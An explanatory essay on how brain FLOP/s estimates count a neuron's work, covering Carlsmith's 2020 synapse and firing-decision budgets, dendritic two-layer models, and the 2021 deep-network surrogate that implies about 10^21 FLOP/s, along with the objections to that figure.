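# Single-neuron complexity and dendritic computation as evidence on brain FLOP/s estimates

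## How brain FLOP/s estimates count the work of a neuron

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals, and between 10^14 and 10^15 connections among them. Researchers have tried for decades to express the brain's activity in computing terms, usually as a number of operations per second. Most of their estimates treat a neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs and emits a pulse when the total is high enough. Research on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, suggests that a neuron does more than that. Whether the estimates are therefore too low, and by how much, depends on how many operations they already assign to each neuron.

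### From synapse to spike

Much of the research on dendrites concerns the pyramidal neuron, the most common excitatory cell in the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain). Its cell body, or soma, is roughly pyramid-shaped. One long dendrite extends from the tip towards the brain's surface and branches there, and shorter dendrites spread from the base. A single thin fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's output to other cells.

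Like other neurons, the cell keeps a voltage across its membrane, about 70 millivolts lower inside than outside at rest. Input arrives at synapses, where the axon branches of other neurons almost touch its dendrites. When a pulse reaches the end of a branch, it releases a chemical that crosses the gap and opens channels in the dendrite's membrane. Charged atoms flow through, slightly raising or lowering the local voltage, depending on the kind of synapse. These changes spread along the dendrite and combine at the soma. If the voltage there rises to about −55 millivolts, other channels open rapidly and the cell produces a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon to the next synapses.

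A point neuron is a model that keeps a neuron's adding and threshold but leaves out its dendrites. It multiplies each input by a synaptic weight, which represents the strength of the synapse. It then sums the weighted inputs at a single point and passes the sum through one nonlinearity, a function whose output is not proportional to its input. The location of an input on the dendritic tree does not affect the result.

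In a real neuron, the way inputs combine depends on where they arrive on the dendrites. A dendrite's electrical resistance, capacitance and shape are enough to make two inputs on the same branch combine differently from two inputs on separate branches. Dendrites also have voltage-dependent channels and can produce local spikes. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage, so neighbouring inputs can amplify each other.

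### What a FLOP/s figure is for

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer reaches about 4 × 10^17. FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or how fast data moves, which are often the bottleneck in brain simulation, so FLOP/s estimates are for a machine that has enough of both.

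AI forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil have used estimates of the brain's FLOP/s to help predict when hardware might suffice for human-level performance. Ajeya Cotra later used such an estimate as one input in calculating how much computing power it would take to train a system that performs at that level.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) used four methods to estimate brain FLOP/s and consulted more than 30 experts. He gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do.

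The method estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does. It does not identify the minimum or a unique equivalent. Carlsmith compares the task to that of a builder who wonders whether a pile of bricks is enough for a bridge and has one old bridge to look at. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but fewer might be too. If it is made of steel, no particular number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. This matters for dendrites because finding that neurons are more complicated than the models does not by itself raise the estimate. The added complexity has to affect what the brain can do, and it has to require more FLOP/s than the estimate already allows for.

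### Charging for synapses

Carlsmith starts from the premise that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can then leave out the rest of the cell's biology. The bill has four items:

Total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

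"Firing decision" is the usual name for the step from a neuron's synaptic inputs to a spike or no spike.

For synaptic transmission the sum is short. Multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second, and then by the FLOP needed per spike. The low and high ends are:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

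Carlsmith assumes a lower firing rate than many older estimates, which often used about 100 spikes per second. His main reason is that the brain's energy supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the true average is nearer 10, the top of the range rises tenfold.

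One FLOP per spike is the lowest plausible estimate. Since a spike either happens or doesn't, the model can add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage without multiplying anything. The high estimate of 100 FLOP per spike includes a safety margin. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose own lower bound for the brain was 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, allowed 40 FLOP to follow the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over 20 milliseconds. The low and high estimates for the whole brain differ by a factor of 10,000, of which a factor of 100 comes from uncertainty about anatomy and firing rates and the other factor of 100 from the choice of model.

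### Charging for firing decisions

Firing decisions add a non-negligible amount to the total, even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for every neuron, because Carlsmith counts the two differently. A synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, since on a simple model its weight doesn't change between spikes. But the neuron's voltage keeps changing, and the usual models update it at every time step, often a thousand times a second or more.

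A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, receives an average of one spike per millisecond. At the low estimate of one FLOP per spike, the synapses require one FLOP in that millisecond, while updating the neuron with a popular simple model takes 13 FLOP, so the neuron update accounts for most of the computation.

Carlsmith gives several prices for firing decisions, scaled up to 10^11 neurons. The cheaper ones are these:

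| Model | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a standard component of artificial neural networks: it passes on the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and gives zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's model follows two quantities, the voltage *v* and a recovery variable *u* that pulls the voltage back down:

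*v*′ = 0.04*v*² + 5*v* + 140 − *u* + *I*

*u*′ = *a*(*bv* − *u*)

Here *I* is the input current. When *v* reaches a peak, the model registers a spike, resets *v* to a value *c* and adds *d* to *u*. A modeller can imitate many firing patterns, including bursts, by adjusting *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, developed from experiments on the squid giant axon, tracks the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels. "Single compartment" means that the model uses one voltage for the whole cell.

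The FLOP counts are less certain than the table suggests. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the Izhikevich model at 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for a coarse run, but at hundreds or thousands for higher accuracy or smaller time steps. At a thousand FLOP per millisecond, the middle row would rise to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as Hodgkin-Huxley. Part of the difference between those two rows therefore comes from how accurately the equations are solved rather than how much biology they include.

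None of the three models has dendrites. Carlsmith's list also includes models that represent their effects, among them a deep network that would bring the brain to about 10^21 FLOP/s, but he takes 10^17 as the high end for firing decisions. He thinks even a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably overkill, because simpler models have had decent success at predicting spikes, including a two-layer model of a neuron with dendrites. Artificial networks also do impressive things with units as crude as the ReLU, and he has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree with him. He still names dendritic computation as probably the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate.

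Estimates can differ by three orders of magnitude or more depending on when operations are counted, even if nothing about the neurons changes. If a simulation updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, a single FLOP per update gives 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar, by contrast, appears to count the FLOP for a firing decision only when the neuron spikes. At one spike per second, and 1,200 FLOP for a millisecond of Hodgkin-Huxley, this lowers the bottom row of the table from 10^17 to about 10^14. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, suggested a related way to reduce the count, which is to let inputs accumulate over several time steps and then compute the whole output pattern at once.

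### Learning and other signalling

Experience changes the weights of synapses, so a model that matches the brain must also be able to learn. There is no agreed account of how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looks at how much compute known learning rules need. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard training method in machine learning, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, in which each synapse has several interacting variables, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Carlsmith estimates that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse, the same range as for transmission, but says the true figure could be lower because many of the changes are slow. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording would count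 more than synapses, because he thinks the brain may also be tuning its ion channels, which are far more numerous.

Other signalling includes chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, the non-neuronal cells known as glia, and gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one cell to another. Carlsmith guesses that these add little, since most of them are slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than ordinary synaptic signals. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if each required as many FLOP/s as a neuron, they would at most roughly double the estimate. Gap junctions are harder to dismiss because they pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, and a model may have to update them at every time step. In that case, they would need to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to remain a minor part of the estimate. His main argument for leaving them out is that neuroscientists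 treat their role as minor.

Altogether this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he did not derive the similar ranges for transmission, firing decisions and learning independently, so they do not support one another. He began with one FLOP per spike and looked at what a cushion of two orders of magnitude would cover.

### The overall judgement, and a later estimate

Carlsmith also considers the other methods and thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

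Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate stronger than those for a higher one, and one of them is a test of the method. Suppose someone who did not understand a V100 chip tried to estimate its computing power from its parts. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock rate of about 10^9 ticks per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14. The estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000 because it counts the parts instead of the work they do together. Carlsmith concedes that the test is limited, because we know that a higher-level description captures everything useful the V100 does, but nobody has shown this for the brain. Counting the wrong parts can also make an estimate too low.

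In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues considered the stricter goal of emulation, in which the model has to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics as well as its outputs. They call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Their own calculation covers two cases. The less demanding case uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons with a single equation for a voltage that slowly drains away. The more demanding case uses a compartmental model, which divides each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments with separate voltages, and synapses whose strength varies with recent use. They conclude that a human brain would require a large cluster, but no more than a system like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 processors have a theoretical peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

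A machine of that size suggests a higher figure than Carlsmith's, but much of the difference can come from whether synaptic operations are counted at every time step or only when spikes arrive. Simulations of this kind typically update every neuron and synapse each 0.1 milliseconds. At one FLOP per synapse per update, the synapses alone require 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. When Zanichelli and colleagues count synaptic operations only when spikes arrive, their totals fall by several orders of magnitude, even though the five-compartment neurons are still updated at every time step. Using five compartments would raise the Hodgkin-Huxley row from about 10^17 to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, ignoring the computation needed for currents between them.

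The 2025 estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues gives little reason to change the range. On dendrites, it is not independent evidence, because they cite Carlsmith for the view that a handful of compartments can capture dendritic computation. They add that a highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron, with the required compute rising in proportion.

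## The two-layer model of 2003 and what it adds to the estimate

Estimating how many FLOP/s dendrites add requires a description of what they do that is simple enough to count operations in. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) supplied one in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*. They started from a compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron in CA1, part of the hippocampus. The entry for the model's code in the ModelDB archive, *CA1 pyramidal neuron*, lists ten kinds of ion current and four kinds of receptor, including NMDA receptors.

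In each simulated trial, Poirazi and colleagues activated dozens of synapses at high frequency, in varied arrangements across the branches of the cell's long dendrite, and recorded how fast the cell fired. A short formula turned out to predict the firing rate well:

firing rate = *g*(*α*₁*s*(*n*₁) + *α*₂*s*(*n*₂) + … + *α*ₖ*s*(*n*ₖ))

Each term stands for one of the cell's several dozen thin end branches, and *n* is the number of active synapses on that branch. The function *s* is a sigmoid, which stays low for a few inputs, then climbs steeply and levels off. The weight *α* reflects how strongly the branch affects the soma, and *g* converts the weighted sum into a firing rate. The model has the same form as a conventional two-layer artificial neural network, with the branches as the first layer and the soma as the second.

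A made-up example shows what the extra layer does. Suppose *s*(*n*) = 1/(1 + e^(8−*n*)), every weight is 1, and 20 synapses are active. With five synapses on each of four branches, each branch contributes about 0.05 and the soma receives 0.19. With ten on each of two branches, each contributes 0.88, totaling 1.76. With all 20 on one branch, that branch saturates and contributes about 1. A point neuron with equal synaptic weights would respond identically in all three cases.

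According to Carlsmith, the two-layer formula explained 94% of the variance in the detailed model's responses, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Adding the subunits therefore removed about two thirds of the unexplained variance, but the single-layer network already accounted for most of the variance, even on patterns chosen to be very uneven in space. Both figures measure how well a simple model approximates a complicated one, and nobody knows exactly how well the complicated one approximates a real cell. Poirazi and colleagues also limited their conclusion to the case where neurons communicate through average firing rates. A formula that predicts the rate correctly may still fail to predict the timing of individual spikes.

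### The test in living tissue

If the two-layer model is right, two inputs should combine differently on the same branch than on separate branches. Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested this in 2004 in living tissue from the rat cortex. They placed two stimulating electrodes beside the thin dendrites of a pyramidal neuron, fired each alone, then both together, and measured the voltage at the soma. If the neuron just adds its inputs, the response to both together equals the sum of the two separate responses.

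When the inputs were on different branches, the joint response nearly always equalled the sum of the separate responses. When both electrodes were on the same branch, 20 to 40 micrometres apart, only weak inputs added normally. Above a threshold of about 3 millivolts at the soma, the joint response jumped to roughly two and a half times the sum. Very strong inputs produced slightly less than the sum, probably because one or both had already set off a local spike. The model assumes this S-shaped response. Drugs that block NMDA receptors removed the boost in seven of ten neurons and cut it by about 80% in the other three.

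Earlier experiments had mostly found that inputs simply added up, or combined to less than their sum, possibly because the result depends on how the experimenter stimulates the cell. Polsky's team used pairs of pulses, and single pulses gave a weaker boost with a higher threshold. In a companion paper to the 2003 study, summarised on ModelDB, the same three researchers had warned that seemingly harmless design choices like this could change the conclusion.

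The experiment is good evidence for the first layer of the model, but it measured voltages too small to make the cell fire, so it doesn't show how much the subunits change a neuron's output. It also makes the subunits harder to count, because inputs far apart on the same branch added linearly, which suggests that a long branch can contain several subunits. A cell with several dozen branches might then have a hundred or more subunits.

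### Models with fewer subunits

Other results suggest that a model can often work with far fewer subunits. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018), whose work Carlsmith cites, predicted the voltage at the soma of a detailed model of a cortical pyramidal neuron, using input patterns like those in a living brain. They allowed for a hierarchy of subunits, but a model close to a point neuron, with a single nonlinearity applied to the sum of all the inputs, was already more than 90% accurate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 82% from 2003, because the two studies predicted different quantities from different inputs. Still, the result suggests that the arrangement of inputs matters less under ordinary conditions than in trials designed to vary it.

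Li and colleagues (2019) added one current to the point neuron to represent how synaptic currents on different parts of the dendrites interact. Their model reproduced the voltage at the soma of a neuron with complex dendrites and could perform a range of dendritic computations. The compute it needs depends on how many interactions the extra current has to cover. A neuron with 1,000 synapses has about 500,000 pairs of them, so even a model without dendrites could need a lot of compute.

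Several neuroscientists expect the extra computation to be small. Anthony Zador devoted much of his PhD to the idea that dendrites are what separates brains from artificial networks. He later came to think that a handful of artificial neurons could replace each biological one, according to Open Philanthropy's published notes from its conversations with experts. Markus Meister suggests using two point neurons for a cortical pyramidal cell, one for the soma and one for the far end of the long dendrite, which roughly doubles the computation.

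There are two reasons to be cautious about the high accuracy figures. First, Shaul Druckmann points out in the same notes that many dendritic nonlinearities have a stronger effect when inputs arrive close together in time and place. There is evidence that inputs cluster this way in living brains, so a test with randomly scattered inputs can make a neuron look simpler than it is. Second, small errors can be important. Stephen Baccus gives the example of a retina model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes, an error that might barely lower the model's correlation with the real response.

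### The tree-structure argument

Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on the project, with a more general argument that dendrites cannot add much. Suppose dendritic computation applies nonlinearities to sums of subsets of the inputs. Because dendrites form a tree, signals only merge on the way to the soma. Each merger turns two or more signals into one, so 1,000 inputs can merge at most 999 times. If a nonlinearity happens only where signals merge, or once at each input, the number of nonlinearities can't greatly exceed the number of inputs.

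Carlsmith's example allows 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a nonlinearity, which is generous: a standard sigmoid takes about 4. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the comparison is:

Point neuron: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Ten subunits of 100 inputs each: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Each subunit takes 11 FLOP, 10 for its nonlinearity and 1 to add its output at the soma. Ten subunits raise the total by about 11%. The maximum of 1,000 subunits, one for every input, would add 11,000 FLOP, so Carlsmith caps the increase at about elevenfold. If a nonlinearity takes 4 FLOP, the cap is about fivefold.

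The dendritic tree limits the computation because each subunit receives only some of the inputs. In a fully connected layer, 1,000 subunits with 1,000 inputs each would need a million additions. Barak Pearlmutter and Adam Marblestone, two of the experts consulted, found the argument plausible, and Pearlmutter thought dendrites would probably increase the computation required by only a small constant factor.

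The argument limits the number of nonlinearities but only assumes that each one takes little compute. Druckmann objected that it is only a guess that small multi-layer networks can capture a neuron's response to realistic inputs. Ten layers might be manageable, he said, but 500 would not be, and nobody knows the true number. Spikes that travel back from the soma into the dendrites are another complication, because signals then flow in both directions.

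### What happens when the neuron is updated every millisecond

A more immediate problem is that the example counts operations for all 1,000 inputs at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's estimate counts them only for the spikes that arrive, about one per millisecond across all 1,000 synapses if each receives one per second. The subunits may need updating whether or not a spike has arrived, so the elevenfold cap doesn't apply when inputs are counted Carlsmith's way.

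Carlsmith considers a neuron with 100 subunits of ten synapses each. A point neuron needs 11 FLOP per millisecond, 1 for the synapses and 10 for its nonlinearity. With the subunits, the neuron needs about 1,110, or a hundred times as many. That is roughly 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^17 for 10^11 neurons, compared with 10^14 for the synapses alone. The table applies the same FLOP counts per operation to other numbers of subunits and to a time step of 10 milliseconds.

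| Subunits per neuron | FLOP per neuron per 1 ms step | FLOP/s for the brain, 1 ms steps | FLOP/s for the brain, 10 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 121 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| 40 | 451 | 4.5 × 10^16 | 4.6 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1,111 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 1,000 | 11,011 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^17 |

The row with 40 subunits is closest to the model of 2003, which has several dozen branches. Even at 1-millisecond steps, its estimate stays below 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for firing decisions, but it is well above 10^15 FLOP/s, which he thinks is more likely than not to be enough for the whole brain. Which column is right therefore matters to a reader who accepts the lower figure because simple neuron models do well.

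The coarser column seems the better guide for the two-layer model. The model predicts an average firing rate, and an average over tens or hundreds of milliseconds doesn't need to be recalculated every millisecond. Dendrites also seem fairly slow. In the 2004 experiment, two inputs on one branch could still boost each other when they arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart, although the effect weakened as the gap grew. This reasoning doesn't apply to the deep network of 2021, which was trained for the harder task of predicting each spike to the millisecond.

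A programmer could also reduce the compute by updating a subunit only when one of its synapses receives a spike. With 1,000 spikes per second and about 12 FLOP for each spike and the update it causes, the neuron needs about 12,000 FLOP/s, plus whatever the soma needs. For the whole brain, the dendrites and synapses would then need about 10^15 FLOP/s. The compute for the subunits again depends on the number of inputs, so roughly the same elevenfold cap applies. This method works only if the model doesn't need to track how each subunit's response fades between spikes, or can calculate the fading with little computation when the next spike arrives.

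Another reason the table probably overstates the total is that it gives every neuron the same dendrites. A 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, which Open Philanthropy cites, found only about 19% of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are cerebellar granule cells, which have just four or five short dendrites each. If only the 16 billion or so cortical neurons have 100 subunits each, the subunits take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 1-millisecond steps, instead of 10^17.

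### Two estimates that charged more

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil estimated an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating a brain in enough detail to preserve a personality. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil assumed 10^14 connections and a reset time of five milliseconds, which gives about 10^16 synaptic events per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover nonlinear interactions in the dendrites.

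Kurzweil's allowance for dendrites is less extravagant than his total suggests. A neuron with 100 subunits, updated every millisecond, needs about the same 1,000 FLOP for each spike it receives, if its synapses average one spike per second. At one spike per second, his 10^14 connections and 1,000 calculations per spike would give 10^17 calculations per second. Most of the gap between his figure and Carlsmith's range comes from his assumption that synapses are active a hundred or more times as often.

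In a 2015 blog post, Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, which slides a grid of weights, called a filter, across its inputs. The filter for a cerebellar granule cell measured 3 × 4 × 5, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps. The filter for a Purkinje cell, a much larger cerebellar neuron with around 100,000 synapses, measured 10 × 1,000 × 5. He chose five time steps because people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

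Dettmers attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, and the Purkinje filter shows how the total can become so large. Applying the filter's 50,000 weights at each of 100,000 inputs over five time steps, with a multiplication and an addition each time, takes 5 × 10^10 FLOP. Repeating this 200 times per second for the 100 million Purkinje cells he assumes takes 10^21 FLOP/s.

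The tree-structure argument rules out this kind of all-to-all calculation. A synapse sits on one branch and its signal follows one path to the soma, so the signal doesn't need to be combined with 50,000 different weights. Using Carlsmith's FLOP counts, a Purkinje cell with a separate nonlinearity for each of its 100,000 synapses would need about 6 × 10^6 FLOP for five time steps, roughly 8,000 times fewer than the all-to-all calculation. Dettmers also says that Purkinje cells sum their dendritic signals linearly, which is a reason to lower the estimate, because consecutive linear steps can be collapsed into a single weighted sum.

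He calls the figure a lower bound because it omits protein signalling, changes in gene activity, glia and much else. Those omissions matter if the processes affect what the brain can do and take a lot of computation to model, but they don't justify the amount of computation he attributes to the dendrites.

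## The deep-network model of 2021 and the figure of 10^21 FLOP/s

The two-layer model predicts a neuron's firing rate. Predicting the timing of each spike to the millisecond is harder, and a 2021 deep-network model built to do so led to an estimate of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientists Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the output of a compartmental model of a neuron from its inputs. These surrogate networks stand in for the neuron model without copying its parts. The team posted a first preprint in 2019, and *Neuron* published the work in 2021.

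### Training a network to imitate a neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues first tried the method on a neuron known to be simple, an integrate-and-fire neuron with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. At every millisecond, the surrogate network received the input spikes from the previous 80 milliseconds and predicted whether the neuron would spike. A network with a single hidden unit, which applies a nonlinearity to one weighted sum, was enough. Its learned weights faded exponentially with the age of a spike, as the effect of an input does in the integrate-and-fire model.

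The main target was Etay Hay and colleagues' 2011 model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model has 12 kinds of ion channel, and the simulation divides the dendrites into 639 compartments. Beniaguev's team placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, for 1,278 inputs in all, and sent in random spikes at rates that varied over time. At its maximum, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four.

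Ordinary fully connected networks failed to fit this cell, however deep or wide the team made them. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units each succeeded. At every time step, each unit in such a network applies the same set of weights to a short stretch of recent activity in the layer below. The published version gives a range of five to eight layers.

The team judged the spike predictions by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond in which the cell spiked than to a random one in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; the seven-layer network reached 0.9911. It also explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the soma.

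Even with an AUC this high, the model can make many errors, because the cell is silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. To turn probabilities into spikes, the team chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two per second for a cell that fires once per second. Some of these are probably near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as both a false alarm and a missed spike.

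### The role of NMDA receptors

Beniaguev and colleagues suspected that the voltage-dependent NMDA receptors made the cell hard to imitate, partly because their current lasts for tens of milliseconds. To test this, they removed the NMDA currents, leaving only AMPA receptors, whose channels don't depend on voltage, at the excitatory synapses. They also increased the input so that the cell still fired about once per second.

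Without NMDA currents in the cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had done on the full cell, with an AUC of 0.9913 and 95.0% of the voltage variance explained. A one-layer network of the same width reached an AUC of only 0.9769 on the full cell. The single-unit network still failed on the cell without NMDA currents, so other features of the cell also make it more complex than a point neuron.

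The team also simulated a single branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses, and a network with just four hidden units was enough to capture the branch's effect on the soma. One of the four units responded more strongly to inputs that arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the soma. The deep network became necessary when hundreds of such synapses interacted across the whole dendritic tree.

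### Converting the network into FLOP/s

Carlsmith converted the network into FLOP/s by counting its weights. Every weight requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, and he took each unit to cover 35 time steps:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 steps × 128 units = 5.7 million multiply-adds

Other six layers: 6 × 128 inputs × 35 steps × 128 units = 3.4 million multiply-adds

The total is about 9.2 million multiply-adds per millisecond, which he rounded to 10 million. At two FLOP each and 1,000 milliseconds per second, one neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev told him the calculation looked about right.

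The same conversion overstates the computation needed for an integrate-and-fire neuron by a factor of about 3,000. The neuron's surrogate has 100 × 80 = 8,000 weights, so it needs 16,000 FLOP per millisecond. Running the integrate-and-fire model directly takes about 5 FLOP per millisecond, plus one addition whenever a spike arrives, which happens about every three milliseconds. The surrogate needs more because it is a convolutional network and doesn't store a running voltage. It recomputes the effect of the last 80 milliseconds at every step, while the neuron model only updates a stored number. Some of the 10^21 FLOP/s must come from the same inefficiency.

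Another part of the total comes from multiplying by zero, because most of the multiply-adds are in the first layer, where most inputs are zero. The inputs are spikes, and only about 16 arrive per millisecond at the busiest times. If the first layer computes only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith assumes for synapses, it needs about 72,000 additions per millisecond instead of 11 million FLOP. The total for the brain would then fall from 1.8 × 10^21 to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

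Counting by spikes also changes how much computation the NMDA currents seem to add. The one-layer network that the team tried on the full cell used 43 milliseconds of input, so it has about 7 million weights, nearly as many as the seven-layer network. It would need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain under dense counting, so the extra depth seems to add little. But it needs only about 10^19 FLOP/s when counted by spikes, and nearly all of the deep network's computation is then in the later layers.

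Popular accounts summed up the finding as 1,000 artificial neurons for each biological one. This is a fair count of units, since seven layers of 128 make 896 and eight make 1,024. But it doesn't work as a multiplier for a FLOP/s estimate, because FLOP/s depend on how many weights a network has and how often it uses them. A single first-layer unit in this network has 44,730 weights. Existing estimates also don't treat each neuron as one artificial unit. A total of 10^15 FLOP/s already allows 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and the top of Carlsmith's range allows a million. Multiplying 10^15 by 1,000 would give 10^18, about 2,000 times lower than the figure from the network itself.

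A lower estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s also appeared in an online discussion of the paper. The commenter guessed that the network had 100,000 parameters and assumed one FLOP per parameter per millisecond, which gives 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^19 FLOP/s, so the 10^17 figure was a mistake. The guessed parameter count was also too low by a factor of about 90.

### Which neurons the figure applies to

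Multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron in the brain as a large cortical pyramidal cell, although most are small cerebellar granule cells. If only the 16 billion cortical neurons need the deep network, the total is about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The other 70 billion neurons would add less than 10^17 FLOP/s, even if each needed a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model at 1.2 million FLOP/s. Purkinje cells are larger than cortical pyramidal cells, but there are few of them. If there are 100 million, as Dettmers assumes, and each needs ten times as much computation as a cortical cell, they would add about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

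The estimate of 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s is probably too high, because many cortical neurons are not pyramidal and many pyramidal neurons are smaller than those in layer 5. But correcting for this would lower the estimate less than tenfold, and 3 × 10^20 is thousands of times the top of the range.

### Does the neuron need a network this large?

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. Training may fail to find a smaller network that works equally well, and they searched only two kinds of architecture. They thought a more compact model probably existed and released their simulated data so that others could look for one.

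Carlsmith gave the result little weight for the same reason. He added that the network had to predict both the voltage and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's performance may not require, and that in 2020 the work was unpublished and the only result of its kind. He also thought the figure could be too low, for example because the compartmental model might leave out something important about real neurons, or because the network doesn't learn as a neuron does.

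The brain's energy use is a separate reason to doubt the figure. Carlsmith estimates that each second the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP, which supplies most of a cell's energy. If the brain's useful computation were 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, it would perform nine FLOP per molecule. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 1% of the network's figure. This limit depends on a judgement about biological efficiency, so it can't rule the figure out, but it suggests that most of the network's operations are overhead.

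The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving made two further objections. One is that the study has no reverse control, which would measure how many biological neurons it takes to imitate one small artificial network. Imitating one kind of system with another often takes many resources in both directions, because neither is built to behave like the other. If the reverse imitation also takes many neurons, the size of the surrogate is weak evidence about which system is more powerful. Irving guessed that this could easily account for a factor of ten. The 3,000-fold overhead for the integrate-and-fire neuron supports his general point. But a single hidden unit was enough to imitate that neuron, so the pyramidal cell is still clearly the more complex of the two.

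Irving also objects that nobody tested many neurons together. Multiplying the estimate for one neuron by the number of neurons assumes that imitating a group takes as much computation as imitating each member separately. If the cells downstream respond only to the combined activity of a hundred neurons, a model could reproduce that total without predicting every spike. One can easily construct systems in which the extra computation per neuron approaches zero as the group grows. Irving did not know how strong the effect would be in the brain.

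### A smaller network for the same cell

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues used the data that Beniaguev's team had released to build a model that matched the deep network with about a thousandth as many parameters.

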